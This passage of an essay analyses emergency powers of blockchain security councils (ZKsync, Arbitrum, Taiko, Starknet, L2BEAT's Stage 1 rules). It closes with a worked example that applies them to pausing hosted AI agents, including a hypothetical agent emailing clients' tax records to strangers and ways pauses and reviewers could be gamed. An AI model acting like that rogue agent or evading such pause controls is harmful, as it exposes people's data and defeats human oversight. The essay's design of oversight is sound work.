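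ZKsync's *Schedule 2* has much shorter limits, and once a freeze expires anyone may lift it. The council can freeze the protocol for at most seven and a half days by using both kinds of freeze. To freeze it again, the council needs an emergency upgrade, which takes nine signatures from the council, five from a separate body called the guardians and three from the ZKsync Foundation. OpenZeppelin (2024) pointed out that such an upgrade resets the timers, so another hard freeze can follow. The three bodies could therefore keep the protocol frozen indefinitely, but they would have to agree again about once a week.

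Short limits suit ZKsync only if its engineers can usually find a fix within a week. If a limit is too short, an attack can resume before the defenders have a fix. Balancer's older pools are the extreme case, because the power itself had expired.

### Temporary powers tend to stay

Repeated renewal can turn a temporary power into a permanent one. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel, which has renewed its state of emergency repeatedly since 1948. Some of its laws may depend on the declaration, so ending the emergency would mean replacing them. People who rely on an emergency power have a reason to renew it even when the original danger has passed.

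ZKsync's emergency upgrades became routine in a different way, through preventive patches. The ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five upgrades between January and August, all of which fixed flaws that nobody was known to be exploiting. In August the council proposed *[GAP-5] Update Emergency Upgrade Terminology and Classification* (2026), which renamed "emergency upgrades" as "instant upgrades" and separated preventive patches from responses to attacks. The proposal passed with 818 million votes in favour and about 30,000 against.

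The new name is more accurate, and the council had a good reason to act quickly, because an ordinary vote would have revealed the flaws before they could be fixed. But the word "emergency" also let critics object when the power was used unnecessarily, and that objection is harder to make about an "instant" upgrade.

A design can limit emergency powers by making later renewals harder than the first. South Africa's parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, but needs 60% for later extensions. A design can also let a power end without a vote. The naming service ENS gave a council the power to cancel its DAO's proposals. A captured council could cancel any proposal to remove it, so the design lets anyone take away the council's power after two years. StakeWise, by contrast, relied on a vote to give up its power to replace stolen tokens.

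### Notice before a change

Advance notice of a change helps users, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw that the change would fix. Most councils therefore have one procedure with a delay and another without.

Taiko requires more council votes for a fast upgrade than for an ordinary one. Five of its nine council members can approve an ordinary upgrade, which then waits while token holders can veto it. Seven members must agree to skip the wait and the veto. On Arbitrum, the council needs nine signatures whether it upgrades immediately or uses the ordinary route, which takes about 17 days. Taiko's rule seems better on this point, because members who want to avoid scrutiny have to persuade two more colleagues.

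Taiko also encrypts emergency upgrades until they take effect, so that council members can read them but attackers can't. Only the nine members could therefore catch a harmful upgrade beforehand. According to L2BEAT, the team gives them few tools for checking upgrades, which are especially hard to verify on the small devices many signers use.

Advance notice of an upgrade gives users little protection if someone can pause withdrawals during the notice period. If an operator gives seven days' notice of an unwanted upgrade and then pauses withdrawals for six of them, users have one day to leave. L2BEAT recommends accounting for the length of the pause when setting the notice period, so in this example users would need at least 13 days' notice to be guaranteed seven days to leave.

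### Who chooses the council, and who can remove it?

Elections give token holders some control without requiring them to vote during an attack. On Arbitrum, they elect six of the council's twelve members at a time. The council needs nine signatures to veto an upgrade that the DAO has approved, so token holders can prevent vetoes by electing four members who will refuse to sign. To control the council, a group would need nine loyal members, which would take at least two elections because only six seats are available at a time.

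Frisson, in *[CONSTITUTIONAL] AIP*, proposed lengthening members' terms from one year to two and holding elections once a year. The vote succeeded, and Arbitrum DAO's *[Constitutional] AIP* later set out matching changes to the DAO's constitution. Less frequent elections would save work and slow a takeover, but voters would have to wait longer to replace a bad member.

ZKsync's council has no fixed terms. Under ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, a senior official of the ZKsync Association chose the first members, who serve until someone removes or replaces them. Delegates can vote to remove a member. If the council refuses to approve the removal, the guardians can approve it instead, and it takes effect after a 30-day review and a short delay. The guardians can also veto a removal, so the council's independence from voters depends partly on the guardians.

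Whoever pays a council may be able to end it, as Scroll's team did. One funding plan for ZKsync's council let token holders cancel the funding at any time before 15 August 2026. It also required public reports twice a year on emergency upgrades, response times and spending. This gives voters more control than they had at Scroll, but members whose pay depends on voters may hesitate to block a popular but dangerous upgrade.

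### What should a council publish?

Users need to know at least who the council's members are, who signed and why. Names help users notice when several members have the same employer. Reasons let them judge whether the council treats similar cases alike, which was the complaint about Arbitrum's lack of published criteria.

Full disclosure could put council members in danger, since criminals might threaten or try to deceive them. Base names the organisations on its council but not the people who represent them. Scroll did not publish which address belonged to which member, so outsiders could not tell who had signed.

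L2BEAT notes that when an Arbitrum member doesn't sign, nobody can tell from the public signature record whether they objected or were unavailable. This ambiguity makes it easier for members to resist pressure from the operator, but voters can't easily find out who blocked a decision.

Technical details of a flaw are much less sensitive after it is fixed. ZKsync's council described each of its five patches in one sentence and decided not to publish full reports, even after fixing the flaws, because it thought more detail would create further risk. That could be right if related systems still had similar flaws. But without the reports, outsiders have to trust the council's judgement that each patch was necessary. Promising to publish after a fixed period, perhaps six months, would address most of the danger and still let users eventually check that judgement.

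### Can users leave?

A user who can leave doesn't have to win a vote or trust the council's reasons. This is central to L2BEAT's requirements for a Stage 1 rollup. Besides its rules on council size and notice of upgrades and its limits on pauses by outsiders, L2BEAT sets these conditions:

- Apart from a bug, the only way to block withdrawals indefinitely or approve a false one is to compromise at least 75% of the security council.
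- The public knows the council members' names or pseudonyms.
- On a rollup that relies on challenges to catch false withdrawals, challengers have at least five days.
- The project publishes the code behind its proofs, so that users can check the system and produce proofs themselves if the operator stops.

The last item comes from L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*, announced in February 2026. The five-day minimum was seven days until April, when L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* reduced it. The shorter minimum lets users withdraw sooner but gives honest challengers less time to stop a theft. L2BEAT sets aside one of the five days in case an attacker bribes Ethereum's validators to leave out a challenge, and the other four in case the network fails. Four days is eight times as long as the worst such failure in Ethereum's history.

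Users may still need the council's help to leave. On Starknet, if the company's machine stops processing transactions or ignores a user, three of the twelve council members can take over. L2BEAT doubts that they could run the necessary equipment quickly, and notes that nobody has specified how a blocked user would contact them. It has proposed that Stage 1 rollups stay safe and let users leave even if the council is permanently inactive.

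Starknet's *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update* argues that this test belongs at Stage 2, because Stage 1 is meant for systems that still rely on an honest council. This is fair as a point about labels, although Starknet's own rating was at risk. Users who want their money back are still better off with a way out that works without the council.

Ratings put some pressure on projects to keep these promises. Arbitrum's DAO approved L2BEAT's *Constitutional AIP*, which changed Arbitrum's council so that the rollup could stay at Stage 1. But projects can also treat a minimum as a target. One proposal to cut ZKsync's council from twelve members to eight cited L2BEAT's minimum of eight. L2BEAT can also be lenient. When a configuration mistake left Arbitrum with a challenge period of six days and eight hours, below the seven-day minimum, L2BEAT kept Arbitrum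 at Stage 1 because it was already discussing lowering that minimum.

### A worked example for AI agents

Suppose a company hosts AI agents for thousands of customers and adopts three rules. The company may pause one agent for 24 hours. A longer pause requires approval from three of five outside reviewers. Changing the rules requires approval from four of the five and seven days' notice to customers.

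At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an accountant's agent starts emailing clients' tax records to strangers. The operator pauses it within minutes, without waiting for anyone. Unless three of five reviewers respond by Sunday morning, the pause expires and the agent could start sending records again. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of being unreachable that weekend, there is a 32% chance that fewer than three will respond.

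Letting a pause expire is safer on a rollup, where the system usually works properly once it restarts, than on this platform, where the system that restarts is the source of the danger. The platform could borrow Buterin's idea and let any one reviewer extend the pause by 48 hours. The chance that all five reviewers are unreachable is about 1%.

Suppose a dishonest operator wants to get rid of a customer's agent because it keeps recommending a competitor's products. The operator pauses the agent for 24 hours, lets the pause expire, and pauses it again a minute later. It could repeat this all year without asking the reviewers, so the 24-hour limit would not stop it from keeping the agent out of use.

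A seven-day cooling-off period between pauses would limit the operator to stopping the agent for one day in eight, or about 46 days a year. Optimism's rule is stricter and probably better. After pausing an agent, the operator could not pause it again until three reviewers restored that power. If the agent misbehaved again the next day, a single reviewer could approve a 48-hour pause, but only once a month for each agent. An operator with one friendly reviewer could then stop an agent for about 25 days in the first year.

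The rule also has to cover actions that have the same effect as a pause. Otherwise the operator could slow the agent down, take away its tools or raise its price a thousandfold, much as Scroll's team raised fees without needing to go through its council.

If a competitor used forged evidence to convince three of the five reviewers that a harmless agent was stealing data, the original rules would let those three keep the agent paused forever. The platform should limit their pause to 14 days and require four reviewers to renew it. The customer and the two sceptical reviewers would then have two weeks to expose the forgery, and the agent would restart unless a fourth reviewer was also fooled.

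The same three could do more harm by mistakenly trusting a rogue agent. A long pause needs three votes out of five, so any three reviewers can impose one or prevent one. If these three withheld their votes, the agent would restart once the short pauses ran out. The 48-hour extension gives the other two a little time to change their colleagues' minds, but it doesn't solve the problem.

Changing the rules takes four reviewers, so deceiving three would not be enough. If a trick had a 50% chance of working on each reviewer independently, it would fool at least three of them half the time and at least four 19% of the time. The seven days' notice helps only if someone can still stop the change, so reviewers should be able to withdraw their approval during that time.

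| Who acts | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Pause for 24 hours, as often as it likes | Pause for 24 hours, then not again until three reviewers allow it |
| One reviewer | No power | Approve one 48-hour pause per agent each month |
| Three reviewers | Pause for any length of time | Pause for 14 days, with four needed to renew |
| Four reviewers | Change the rules after seven days | The same, but they can withdraw their approval before the change takes effect |

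Who appoints the reviewers matters as much as the thresholds. If the operator appointed two of the five, those two could not impose a long pause on their own, but they could block any change to the rules, including one that limited the operator's powers. A single appointee could do neither without other reviewers' support.

### Who makes the operator obey?

On a blockchain, the code can end a pause even if the person who started it disagrees. An AI platform's operator may own the computers its agents run on. It could then keep an agent switched off after 24 hours, with no validator to turn it back on, or ignore the reviewers' order to stop one. Without outside enforcement, the revised rules work only if the operator chooses to follow them.

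A contract could make the promise binding. The operator could agree to pay customers for every hour of an unauthorised pause, and to set the money aside so that it can't refuse to pay later. But few customers would sue over one lost day. In *the bounded authority problem*, jemhs includes purpose trusts and enforcers among the options for limiting security councils. A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim, and an enforcer can take its trustees to court if they neglect that aim. An AI platform could similarly give one person or organisation the right to sue on behalf of all its customers.

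A law could go further by imposing fines on operators that ignore the reviewers, or by allowing courts to order them to comply. Unlike a contract, it would also bind operators that never wanted outside reviewers. Both methods are slow, though, and an agent can do a lot of damage before a judge hears the case.

Independent custody of keys is faster. An outside custodian could hold a key that the agent needs to make payments, or one that must sign new software before it runs. If the reviewers ordered a stop, the custodian would refuse to use the key. This works only if the operator has no copy of the key and can't redesign the system to work without it. An operator that controls the hardware might be able to copy the key or redesign the system, so someone independent would also have to inspect the system.

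A custodian can stop the operator from running an agent but can't force the operator to keep one running. A customer whose agent stays wrongly paused therefore needs to be able to export its instructions, records and settings during the pause and leave. The customer could then run the agent elsewhere if it uses an open-weight model, but would have to rebuild it on a different model if it uses the operator's own.
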